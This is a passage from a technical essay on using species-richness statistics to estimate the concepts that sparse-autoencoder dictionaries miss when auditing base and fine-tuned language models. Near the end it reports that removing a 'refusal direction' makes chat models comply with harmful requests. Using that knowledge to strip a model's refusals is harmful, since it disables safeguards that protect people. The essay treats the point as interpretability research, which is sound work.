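For the table this is about 419, so the standard deviation is about 20 classes. The estimate has a long upper tail, so they build the 95% confidence interval on a logarithmic scale. It runs from $S_{\text{obs}} + \hat{Q}_0/R$ to $S_{\text{obs}} + \hat{Q}_0 R$, where

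$$R = \exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\log\big(1 + \widehat{\text{var}}/\hat{Q}_0^2\big)}\right)$$

Here $R$ is about 1.92, and the interval is 331 to 415 classes.

Only the lower end of the interval is a safe limit on the number of classes. The interval measures sampling error in the minimum, and the second invented population would usually produce a similar interval despite having more than 4,000 classes. A cautious auditor would report at least 31 unseen classes and leave out the upper figure.

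If there are no duplicates, the formula would divide by zero, so Chao2 changes to

$$\hat{S}_{\text{Chao2}} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\frac{Q_1(Q_1-1)}{2}$$

With 60 uniques, this gives about 1,768 unseen classes. The usual formula would give 1,798 with one duplicate and 899 with two. The estimate isn't very reliable when one more class turning up twice can halve it, so an auditor with very few duplicates needs more documents.

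If there are no uniques, the estimate is zero. Chao and colleagues use this as a stopping rule for fieldwork, treating a survey as complete once every observed species has appeared at least twice. The rule is sensible for deciding when to stop surveying, but the estimate is only a minimum, so a value of zero is consistent with any number of unseen classes.

Chao2 also works for any subset of classes whose membership doesn't depend on the sample, including the behaviour-relevant ones. Suppose 10 of the 60 uniques and 5 of the 30 duplicates have effects above the auditor's threshold. The minimum is then about 10 unseen behaviour-relevant classes, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 42. The auditor has to measure the effects of all 90 uniques and duplicates, but not those of the more common classes.

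### Estimators that use more of the record

Uniques and duplicates aren't the only counts with information about unseen classes. The iChao2 estimator (the "i" stands for "improved") also uses $Q_3$ and $Q_4$, the numbers of classes in exactly three and exactly four documents:

$$\hat{S}_{\text{iChao2}} = \hat{S}_{\text{Chao2}} + \frac{T-3}{4T}\,\frac{Q_3}{Q_4}\max\left(Q_1 - \frac{T-3}{2(T-1)}\,\frac{Q_2Q_3}{Q_4},\ 0\right)$$

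The extra term estimates how far Chao2 falls short. In the first invented population, on average about 10 of the rare classes would appear in exactly three documents and 2.5 in exactly four, and the extra term would be almost exactly zero, as it should be. In the second, about 30 would appear in three documents and 22.5 in four, and the term would add 13 classes. This improves the estimate but still leaves out nearly 3,900 unseen classes.

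ACE and ICE, the abundance-based and incidence-based coverage estimators, set the common classes aside, divide the number of observed rare classes by the estimated coverage of that group, and add a correction for how unevenly the rare classes occur. The resulting estimate can be too high. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) examined a sample of 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 genes, treating a distribution fitted to the data as the truth. The coverage-based method from which ACE developed gave 1.46 times the true ratio of unseen to seen genes, while the Chao1 formula gave about 0.73 times. Chao1 and ACE can also differ widely on the same data. In *Estimating Animal Abundance in Ground Beef Batches Assayed with Molecular Markers*, 297 animals were identified in one batch of beef, and the estimated total was 701 with Chao1 and 1,011 with a version of ACE. Chao2 and iChao2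 are better suited to an auditor who wants to claim "at least this many".

### Why there is no maximum

Suppose a model has 360 classes and we add 10,000 more, each present in one document in 100 million. A sample of 1,000 documents then contains on average $10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 / 100{,}000{,}000 = 0.1$ occurrences of the added classes, and so only 0.1 extra uniques. About nine samples in ten contain none of the added classes. The counts in those samples are the same as they would be without the additions, so no formula based on the counts can detect the difference.

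This leads to a short proof that a useful upper limit is impossible without further assumptions. Let $L$ be any rule that computes a 95% upper limit on the number of classes and is valid for every population. Take a population with $S$ classes and add $K$ more, each with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that any of them appears in $T$ documents is at most $KT\varepsilon$. For the enlarged population, $L$ must be at least $S+K$ in 95% of samples. Since the two populations give the same record except with probability $KT\varepsilon$, the original population must satisfy

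$$\Pr(L \ge S+K) \ge 0.95 - KT\varepsilon$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, the right side approaches 0.95 for every $K$, so the limit must be infinite in at least 95% of samples.

Mao and Lindsay prove closely related results for a model with Poisson-distributed counts, and conclude that confidence intervals for the number of classes must be one-sided. They quote Good, who thought that usually only a lower bound was possible, because there might always be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

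The same problem appears with real data. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (Haegeman, Hamelin and colleagues, 2013) starts with a soil sample of 26,079 bacterial DNA sequences from 2,880 species and constructs three communities that could have produced it, with 10,000, 100,000 and one million species. The rare species make up 0.5% of each community, and all three communities match the rate at which new species accumulated in the sample.

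Presence-or-absence records have the same weakness. Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, uses a dataset of 271 individuals who each had three chances of being recorded. Of these, 187 were recorded once, 56 twice and 28 three times. Models with two groups of individuals, one easier to record than the other, fit these counts exactly with 209, 234, 263 or 297 individuals unseen. The Chao2 formula gives 208, just below the smallest of these four numbers. Mao rejects an earlier claim that such counts reveal essentially nothing about the unseen, because they still support a minimum.

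An upper limit on the number of unseen classes has to come from outside the sample. A fixed dictionary provides one, because 65,536 latents can't produce more than 65,536 classes. Concepts outside the dictionary have no such limit, but the auditor can ignore classes below some frequency $\varepsilon$. If the missing mass is $M$, at most $M/\varepsilon$ unseen classes can have a probability of $\varepsilon$ or more, because the probabilities of any more would add up to more than $M$. In the 1,000-document example, the 95% upper limit on the missing mass was 0.18, which gives an upper limit of 1,800 unseen classes that appear in at least one document in 10,000. Similarly, Colombi and colleagues can put an upper limit on the frequency of the most common unseen class, even though nobody can put one on the number of unseen classes, because adding extremely rare classes doesn't change the frequency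 of the most common one.

### Classes shared by two models

An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning added is comparing two populations, the base model's classes and the fine-tuned model's. The closest classical method estimates how many species two communities share. Chao and two colleagues developed it in 2009, and Chao and Colwell explain it in their review.

Some shared species will be missing from the first sample, the second or both, so counting only the species that appear in both samples gives too low a number. The method calculates a separate minimum for each of these three groups and adds them to the observed number. In the invented example below, the auditor runs each model on a separate set of 1,000 documents. The table omits the factors of $(T-1)/T$ because they are so close to 1.

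| Group of shared classes | Counts that supply the estimate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in both samples | Counted directly | 240 |
| Seen only in the base sample | Of the 240, 20 are in one fine-tuned document and 10 in two | $20^2/(2\times10)=20$ |
| Seen only in the fine-tuned sample | Of the 240, 24 are in one base document and 12 in two | $24^2/(2\times12)=24$ |
| Seen in neither | 4 are in one document of each sample and 1 is in two of each | $4^2/(4\times1)=4$ |

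The total is at least 288 shared classes. The third row is the most useful for an audit. If the fine-tuned sample contains 300 classes, 60 are absent from the base sample and look new. An estimated 24 or more of these also exist in the base model and would have appeared in a larger base sample. So at most about 36 of the 300 are new, but the estimate of 24 has a large sampling error, with a standard deviation of about 13.

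*Saved in translation?* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to medieval tales of chivalry. It treated each story as a species, French and Dutch literature as the communities, and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. It found 38 stories in both languages and estimated that at least 57 had once been shared, with an interval of about 45 to 165. The largest group of missing cases were lost Dutch versions of stories that survive in French.

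Their hardest task was deciding whether a French text and a Dutch text told the same story, especially when only damaged fragments remained. An auditor likewise has to match classes between models. Latents in a fixed dictionary can be matched by number, although fine-tuning may have changed what a latent represents. Concepts outside the dictionary have no numbers, so the auditor has to match them some other way. The formula also assumes that the two samples are independent. Running both models on the same documents would break this assumption, because a rare topic would tend to appear in both records or in neither.

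*Bayesian estimation of community size and overlap from random subsamples* (Johnson and Larremore, 2022) offers an alternative that estimates the overlap and the two unknown community sizes together. Because the method is Bayesian, it can give a range with an upper limit, though that limit depends partly on prior assumptions about the communities.

All these methods estimate what two communities have in common, whereas the auditor mainly wants to know what the fine-tuned model has that the base model lacks. The fine-tuned model has at least 360 classes and shares at least 288 with the base model, but the difference, 72, is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of new classes. Both minimums would hold if the fine-tuned model had exactly 360 classes and the base model had them all, which would mean 0 new classes. They would also hold if the fine-tuned model had 4,300 classes and shared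 288, which would mean 4,012 new ones. A valid minimum for the new classes would require subtracting a maximum for the shared ones, which can't be derived from the counts.

Subtracting one model's total from the other's is no better, and can even get the sign wrong. Haegeman and colleagues simulated two communities, one with a twentieth as many species as the other. Chao's estimator gave the poorer community almost ten times as many species as the richer one. The poorer community had 15 times as many species common enough to affect the sample, while most of the richer community's species were too rare to affect it.

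The auditor can avoid subtraction by applying Chao2 to the new classes alone. Suppose further tests confirm that 30 of the 60 apparently new classes are absent from the base model, and 12 of those 30 are uniques and 6 are duplicates. Chao2 then estimates that at least 12 more new classes remain unseen. The tests must go beyond the base model's 1,000 documents, because about 24 of the 60 classes probably exist in the base model but didn't appear in those documents.

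## Predicting what a larger sample would reveal

The counts set no upper limit on the total number of unseen classes. But an auditor deciding whether to read another 1,000 documents can estimate how many new classes those documents would contain. This is easier than estimating the total because classes too rare to appear in those documents hardly affect the answer.

The best-known version of this question comes from butterfly collecting. In the early 1940s a naturalist named Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer from a formula that I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published in 1956:

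$$118-74+44-24+29-\dots-12+6=75$$

The sum has fifteen terms, because Corbet's table runs from species caught once to species caught fifteen times.

The general formula covers a new sample that is $t$ times as large as the old one. If $Q_i$ is the number of classes in exactly $i$ documents, the Good-Toulmin estimate of the number of new classes is

$$\hat{U}_{\text{GT}} = tQ_1 - t^2Q_2 + t^3Q_3 - t^4Q_4 + \dots$$

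The alternating signs come from a series expansion. Suppose a rare class appears $\lambda$ times on average in a sample of the original size. The original sample misses it with probability of about $e^{-\lambda}$, and the new one includes it with probability of about $1-e^{-t\lambda}$. It therefore counts as a new class with probability

$$e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-t\lambda}) = t\,(\lambda e^{-\lambda}) - t^2\Big(\frac{\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}}{2}\Big) + t^3\Big(\frac{\lambda^3e^{-\lambda}}{6}\Big) - \dots$$

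The expressions in brackets are the probabilities that the class appears exactly once, twice and three times in the original sample. Their sums over all classes are the average values of $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, and the estimate uses the observed counts instead. This works regardless of how common each class is. When $t$ is small, only the first term matters, and the forecast is the missing mass, $Q_1/T$, multiplied by the number of new documents.

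When $t$ is greater than 1, the powers of $t$ grow without limit and the formula becomes unreliable. For four more years of trapping in Malaya, $t$ is 2, and the formula predicts 8,388 new species from Corbet's fifteen counts. Leaving out the last count, the six species he caught fifteen times each, changes the prediction to −188,220. The largest terms come from common species, even though these carry almost no information about unseen ones. If a naturalist nets ten birds of each of the only two species on an island, the formula predicts −2,048 new species in a second sample twice as large as the first.

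### Smoothing the series

Simply cutting the series off after a few terms doesn't work. Orlitsky and colleagues show that for any cut-off there are populations in which the last remaining term dominates the sum and makes the forecast badly wrong. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted had found a better remedy in 1976, in a paper on how many words Shakespeare knew. They shrink the later terms gradually:

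$$\hat{U}_{\text{ET}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}(-t)^i\,\Pr\!\Big(\mathrm{Bin}\big(k,\tfrac{1}{1+t}\big)\ge i\Big)\,Q_i$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(k,q)$ is the number of heads in $k$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The chance of at least $i$ heads falls quickly as $i$ rises, which offsets the growth of $t^i$.

Orlitsky and colleagues explain why this works and generalise it. Cutting the series one term later usually flips the sign of the error, so averaging over many cut-off points cancels much of it. If $L$ is a randomly chosen cut-off, the average is the smoothed Good-Toulmin estimator:

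$$\hat{U}_L = -\sum_{i\ge1}(-t)^i\,\Pr(L\ge i)\,Q_i$$

Efron and Thisted's formula is the case where $L$ is the number of heads in their coin tosses. The version with the best guarantee uses a coin with $q = 2/(2+t)$ and tosses it $k=\lceil\tfrac12\log_3\frac{nt^2}{t-1}\rceil$ times, where $n$ is the sample size. For Corbet's four further years, $q$ is one half and $k$ is 5, the recommended value for a few thousand butterflies. The forecast is then

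$$1.94\times118-3.25\times74+4\times44-3\times24+1\times29\approx121$$

This is a believable figure next to the 75 species expected in the first two of those years.

Smoothing extends the range of reliable forecasts, but only to new samples roughly $\log n$ times the size of the original. Orlitsky and colleagues measure the error as a share of the largest possible number of new classes, and prove that for $t\ge1$ the mean squared error is at most about $n^{-1/t}$, whatever the population. They also prove that no estimator can do much better in the worst case. For the error to shrink towards zero as the sample grows, $t$ must therefore grow more slowly than $\log n$. Squaring the original sample size only doubles this limit.

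The proof of the limit relies on the difficulty of estimating the total number of classes. Adding the classes already seen to a forecast of the new ones in an enormous sample gives an estimate of the total. Statisticians had already proved that, for some populations, any such estimate must have at least a certain error, even when no class is rarer than a known minimum. A reliable forecast far beyond $\log n$ would make the error smaller than that, so it can't exist.

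The guarantee also holds for presence-or-absence records, but it is too loose to help much when the number of new classes is small. With three classes per document, the next 1,000 documents could contain up to 3,000 new classes. An error of 5% of that maximum would be 150 classes, several times the likely number of new classes in the invented audit from earlier sections.

In practice the estimator often does better than the guarantee. Orlitsky and colleagues used a random fifth of *Hamlet* to predict accurately how many distinct words the whole play contains (4,804 out of 31,999 words). Results were similar when they took words from the beginning of the play instead of at random. The smoothed estimator also beat ACE and other established methods on data about human skin bacteria and American surnames.

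### Extrapolating from Chao2

Chao and Colwell give a simpler forecast, which starts from the Chao2 estimate of the number of unseen classes, $\hat{Q}_0$. It divides the missing mass equally among those classes and works out how many would appear in $m$ more documents:

$$\hat{S}(T+m) = S_{\text{obs}} + \hat{Q}_0\left[1-\Big(1-\frac{Q_1}{T\hat{Q}_0+Q_1}\Big)^{m}\right]$$

In the invented audit of 1,000 documents, $\hat{Q}_0$ is about 60, and each unseen class has an estimated one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any given document. Each therefore has a 63% chance of appearing in the next 1,000 documents. The auditor should expect about 38 new classes, which would raise the list from 300 to 338 and the estimated coverage from 98.0% to 99.3%. On the same assumptions, reaching 95% of the Chao2 total of 360 would take about 1,200 documents beyond the original 1,000.

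Chao and Colwell advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample size. The two invented populations from the section on coverage, one with about 60 unseen classes and the other with almost 4,000, show why.

| Further documents | Chao2-based forecast | New classes, first population | New classes, second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 38 | 46 |
| 2,000 | 52 | 52 | 85 |
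| 10,000 | 60 | 60 | 384 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 60 | 2,510 |

Which population the auditor has makes no difference for the next 100 documents. For the next 1,000, the forecast is at most eight classes too low, which is within its sampling error of about 10. By 10,000 documents, the true number can be six times the forecast, because the forecast can never exceed the 60 classes that Chao2 gives as a minimum.

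The smoothed estimator does better in the second population because it also uses the classes that appeared in three and four documents. For 2,000 further documents, its forecasts would average 52 in the first population and 81 in the second, close to the true figures of 52 and 85. But its typical error on a single sample would be about 25 classes, so one sample would often not be enough to tell the two populations apart. For an audit of this size, the Chao2-based forecast is adequate up to double the sample size, and neither method is reliable much beyond that.

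### Software testing as a trial of the method

Software testers can check such forecasts by running more tests. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the software on each and records any crashes. Even if a week of fuzzing finds no bugs, the developers want to know how likely the next input is to reveal one.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as an ecological survey. Each input is a sampling unit, and the classes can be bugs, lines of code or routes through the program. If no bug has appeared, the chance that the next input reveals one is at most the chance that it shows any new class, provided the tester would recognise the bug as a new class. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates and forecasts had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer generated more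 inputs.

This is encouraging, but each input in that evaluation had exactly one of the classes being counted, such as its path through the program. An auditor's documents each contain many classes, which tend to occur together.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows how much difference this can make, using a program with a rarely visited branch of about 1,000 blocks of code. After 99 runs, four blocks have appeared in exactly one run, so $Q_1/T$ is 0.04. Run 100 enters the rare branch, which raises the number of blocks seen in exactly one run to 1,021 and the estimate $Q_1/T$ to 10.2, about 250 times its previous value.

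Their remedy is to divide the number of runs that contain at least one unique by the total number of runs. In the example, this estimate rises only from 0.02 to 0.03. Unlike $Q_1/T$, it estimates the probability that the next run contains anything new. On eight real programs, its median error in estimating that probability was a fifth that of $Q_1/T$. Testers who waited for $Q_1/T$ to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time.

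An auditor can use both estimates. If all 60 uniques came from a single consultation in Latin, $Q_1/T$ would still be 0.06 new classes per document, but Lee and Böhme's estimate would be only one in 1,000. The next document would then be very unlikely to contain a new class, but if it did, it might contain dozens.

#### When the tester adapts

Most modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations on them, rather than drawing inputs at random from a fixed distribution. The probability of reaching a given piece of code therefore changes during the test, and the early counts reflect a way of sampling that the fuzzer no longer uses. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, note that earlier evaluations found that estimators tend to underestimate how much code a fuzzer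 can reach, and suggest this adaptation as a possible cause.

A recent proposal is to wait until the number of classes seen once has fallen to the number seen twice, on the theory that adaptation has little effect by then. The supporting proof covers only the case where all classes are equally common. Attanayake and colleagues have registered a plan to test the idea by comparing adaptive fuzzers with purely random ones on real programs, and by running fuzzers on artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code. Adaptation also complicates decisions about when to stop. For example, Lee, Tantithamthavorn and Böhme consider ending a test once it adds fewer than 10 new branches of code per 15 minutes.

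An auditor who notices a suspicious latent will naturally write more prompts like the one that triggered it. This is a sensible way to find problems, but the counts should exclude those prompts, because a forecast from randomly drawn documents applies only to more documents drawn the same way.

### How many theorems does a language model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the smoothed estimator to language models. Their method, KnowSum, counts pieces of knowledge in a model's answers rather than features in its activations. For mathematical theorems, it has five steps:

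1. Ask the model for 20 theorem names, and repeat the request 30,000 times.
2. Discard names that don't match an entry in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki.
3. Merge different names for the same theorem, treating names that lead to the same web page as one.
4. Count how many theorems appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Use Efron and Thisted's formula to forecast how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers, and add them to the number already seen.

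ChatGPT-4o produced 702 distinct theorems out of an estimated total of 1,189. The older ChatGPT-3.5 produced more, 868, but its estimated total is lower, at 1,064. Li and colleagues find this reversal plausible because the newer model had more training data. They conclude from their tests on theorems and diseases that a model's outputs often contain only part of its knowledge.

The forecasts were checked by splitting the answers at random, using one part to forecast how many new theorems would appear in the rest, and comparing that with the true count. The forecasts were made from a half, a third and a quarter of the answers, with each split repeated 100 times, and they closely matched the true counts. This is good evidence that the method works on real model outputs, but only for new samples up to three times the size of the old one. The published totals extrapolate by a factor of 100. Checking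 one directly would take 60 million more theorem names, and the factor is far beyond the theoretical limit, since the natural logarithm of 600,000 is only about 13.

Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 because the estimates level off at about 80, but the formula levels off regardless of the model's knowledge. With $k = 8$, the value they used for ChatGPT-4o, a theorem seen once adds 7.57 to the forecast at a factor of 80 and 7.65 at a factor of 100, and can never add more than 8. In the second invented population above, this formula would forecast about 310 new classes on average in 100,000 further documents, but the true figure is about 2,510.

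The other weights are large and have alternating signs. At a factor of 100, each theorem seen three times adds 52 to the forecast, and each one seen four times subtracts 65. If one theorem had appeared four times instead of three, the estimated number of unseen theorems for ChatGPT-4o would have fallen from 487 to about 369.

In three of 18 comparisons, Li and colleagues' estimate for a narrow category is larger than their estimate for a broader category that contains it, so the two totals cannot both be correct. For the model DeepSeek-V3, they estimate 241 results with "theorem" in the name, but only 203 in a group that also includes lemmas, laws, formulas and so on. The estimates for Gemini 1.5 Flash are inconsistent in the same way. For Mistral 7B, the estimate is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts but 1,276 for all diseases.

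The choice of $k$ can also largely determine the result. In another of their tests, each model answered 340 biomedical questions and was credited with the subject keywords of the questions it got right. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would estimate the share already seen at 15% for $k=6$, 12% for $k=8$ and 10% for $k=10$. The published shares match these figures for eight of the nine models, and the ninth has 14% instead of 12%. The estimated share in this test therefore depends more on $k$ than on the model.

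Even a perfect forecast would depend on the prompt and sampling settings. Removing the main prompt's requests for variety and rare theorems, asking for 10 names at a time instead of 20, or making the model's choice of words less random generally lowered both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. None of these changes alters the information stored in the model, so the estimate is better understood as the number of theorems the model would eventually name with a particular prompt and settings. This would also explain why a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters has an estimated total of 1,331 theorems, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which gave nearly the same list every time, has only 241.

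An auditor's choice of documents limits a forecast in the same way as the prompt does here.

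## What a base-model dictionary misses, before and after chat tuning

Forecasts based on a fixed dictionary miss every concept that has no latent. Fine-tuning causes some of these omissions, but most of those measured so far already occur on the dictionary's own base model.

### The gap in the original model

The best-known example is a 2024 test of a dictionary with 34 million latents, built for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recall in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. The dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list every borough when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. To look for matching latents, researchers gave the model a short prompt containing a borough's name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token. A language model described what each latent responds to,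 and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the borough.

The test could miss a latent that ranked sixth or had a poor description, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The model might also represent some boroughs as a combination of more general concepts, such as "London" and "south of the river". But an auditor looking for one of those boroughs would still find no entry for it.

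How often a concept appeared in text largely determined whether it had a latent. Chemical elements that people often write about almost always had one, while obscure elements usually didn't. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites a rule of thumb from the same research that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may take a dictionary with a billion latents.

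A rough calculation gives the same answer. Training minimises the average squared error, so a latent is worth having to the extent that it removes error. If concept $i$ is present on a share $f_i$ of tokens, with an average squared strength of $s_i^2$ when present, its own latent can remove at most about $f_i s_i^2$ from the average. A dictionary with $N$ latents therefore tends to cover the $N$ concepts with the highest values of $f_i s_i^2$. Suppose that all concepts are about equally strong and that the $n$th most common one appears on a share $c/n$ of tokens, as word frequencies roughly do. The rarest concept with a latent then has frequency $c/N$, so covering concepts down to frequency $f$ takes

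$$N \approx \frac{c}{f}$$

latents. If $c$ is about 1, a frequency of one in a billion requires a billion latents.

The frequencies in this formula come from the dictionary's training text, which is usually general web text. A particular drug interaction might appear once in 100 million tokens of web text but in one in ten consultations at a clinic. The auditor's 1,000 documents showed that any latent that had not yet fired would probably fire in fewer than about 1% of such documents. This limit does not apply to a concept that has no latent, and such a concept could appear in every document.

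#### Dictionaries for one subject

If the missing concepts are in the model and only the dictionary lacks them, a dictionary trained on more relevant text should find some of them. O'Neill and colleagues tested this by training dictionaries on two Gemma 2 models using 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared these with general dictionaries of the same sizes from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. The specialised dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance on medical text, and their latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations. The general dictionary's clearest latents on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an".

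About 94% of the training examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, so some of the gain may come from learning the exam format. The latents for diseases and anatomy are harder to explain that way.

O'Neill and colleagues also examined the reconstruction error, $x-\hat{x}$, for signs of missing directions. Researchers call this structured part of the error "dark matter". Suppose the dictionary lacks a concept that the model stores along a direction $v$ of length 1. The amount of the concept in an activation is roughly $v\cdot x$, so the error contains

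$$(v\cdot x)\,v$$

This is a linear function of $x$, so a linear map fitted to many pairs of activations and errors can predict it. Another kind of mistake, such as the encoder switching on a latent that should be off, is mostly not linear. A dictionary that made all its reconstructions too small would also leave a linear error, but the team found almost no such shrinkage.

The general dictionaries' errors were more linearly predictable than the medical dictionaries' errors, as we would expect if the general dictionaries lacked more of the medical directions. But the linearly predictable part is again measured in variance, so it could come from a few strong concepts or many weak ones.

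Muhamed and colleagues used less compute to specialise a dictionary. They took a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for an earlier Gemma model and trained it further on 13.9 million tokens of physics-related text. To check rare concepts, they listed the ten words that each latent most promotes in the model's output, then counted how many words from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare words than a dictionary given the same extra training on general text. Words are only a proxy for concepts, but the language model never changed, so the difference comes from the dictionaries alone.

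For the clinics' auditor, many of the medical concepts missing from a general dictionary would therefore be ones that the base model already had.

### Early transfer tests

In 2024, researchers tested how well dictionaries trained on base models transfer to chat models. For each pair of base and chat models, they trained one dictionary on each model, using the same general web text, and applied both to the chat model. They measured explained variance and the rise in prediction loss when the dictionaries' reconstructions replaced the chat model's activations.

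| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat model | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Base model | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 76.1% | 0.43 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 59.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | Chat model | 79.1% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | Base model | −1,499% | 6.99 |

Transfer worked fairly well for Mistral. The base dictionary explained about eight percentage points less variance than the chat dictionary and used more latents per token (126 against 101). Both scored about 99% on the common metric that compares reconstructions with zeroed activations. That metric is generous because zeroing Mistral's activations at this layer raises its loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so almost any sensible reconstruction looks good by comparison.

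Transfer failed completely for Gemma. The reconstruction error was about 16 times the total variance, so explained variance was negative, meaning that the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average activation. The researchers found that the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions differed far more than is usual for such a pair.

The Qwen results are the most useful for judging what an auditor can learn from explained variance. The base dictionary explained 17 points less variance than the chat dictionary, yet it raised the loss by only a little over half as much. One possible reason is that the test used ordinary web text, which the chat model predicts worse than the base model does. A base dictionary that dropped whatever chat tuning had added might make the chat model behave more like the base model, and so predict web text better. In that case, the loss would rise less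 partly because the dictionary had missed the concepts the auditor is looking for.

All these figures exclude tokens with enormous activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and were mainly the start-of-text marker and a few tokens near the start. Including them cut the base dictionary's explained variance on the Mistral chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%, but the increase in loss grew only from 0.10 to 0.14.

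The researchers also ran about 50 instructions through the Mistral chat model and applied both dictionaries to its answers. The model's loss on these answers was 0.16 on its own, 0.46 with the chat dictionary's reconstructions and 0.49 with the base dictionary's. The chat dictionary therefore added 0.30 to the loss, and using the base dictionary instead added only another 0.03. On this small sample, most of the added loss came from what dictionaries miss in general, rather than from using one made for the base model.

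### Six models at three depths

*Feature Drift*, by Galichin and colleagues, is the fullest study of transfer. It covers six ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models, two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each, they trained base-model dictionaries at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network. Every dictionary had 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active on a token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of web text.

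Unexplained variance rose by about 5 percentage points when the base model processed real conversations with chatbots instead of web text. Switching to the chat model's activations on the same conversations added another 2 or 3 points. Most of the rise therefore came from the kind of text and would have occurred without fine-tuning. An auditor can make the same comparison by running both the base model and the fine-tuned model on the audit documents.

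The base dictionaries left about 9 points more variance unexplained than dictionaries trained directly on the chat models. The chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as much text, so the gap might have been wider with equal training.

The Qwen models showed hardly any rise in either step. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base models had already seen a lot of conversation in training, but a rise may also have gone undetected. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that nearly all the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations can lie along a single direction, which dictionaries reconstruct almost perfectly. The paper's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. If the same direction dominated the *Feature Drift* measurements, a large new error in the other directions would hardly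 have changed the total.

#### Which latents fire

Dictionaries might transfer only because fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations clearly differed (cosine similarity below 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Between 13% and 17% of tokens met this threshold, depending on the layer.

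On these tokens, they first compared the dictionary's error with the change that fine-tuning had made:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\hat{x}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

with both quantities averaged over tokens. A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary must capture some of what changed. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

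They then compared the sets of latents that fired in the two models, $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$:

$$\text{intersection ratio} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

These ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, that is about 18 to 67 shared latents. From the two results, they conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes which existing latents fire.

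The results show that old latents can account for much of the change between the models, but there could still be many new concepts. If the explained ratio is 0.5, the remaining squared error is half the squared size of the whole change. Up to half of the change could therefore lie in directions that the dictionary lacks. It is also possible that none of it does, because the error includes whatever the dictionary would have missed in the base model.

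The low intersection ratios are also hard to interpret without a control. The encoder keeps the 100 strongest latents, and the weakest of these may be only slightly stronger than the next few candidates, so any disturbance will replace some of them. Moving the base activations by the same distance in random directions would show how much turnover to expect from a meaningless disturbance.

### Rebuilding the refusal direction

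Galichin and colleagues also tested a single behaviour, refusing harmful requests, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Earlier research found that one direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Removing it makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The team computed this direction as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured just before the answer begins.

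They then tried to rebuild the direction from the base dictionary. They ranked latents by how much more strongly each fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, took the top 64, and found the positive combination of their directions that came closest to the true refusal direction. This combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Choosing latents by their activity in the base model gave only 0.34, and the two sets of 64 had five latents in common.

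A cosine of 0.51 is far above chance, since 64 random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space would reach only about 0.17 at best. But variance depends on squared length, and $0.51^2$ is 0.26, so the 64 latents account for about a quarter of the refusal direction. The remaining three quarters could lie in other latents, in directions the dictionary never had, or in something that fine-tuning added.

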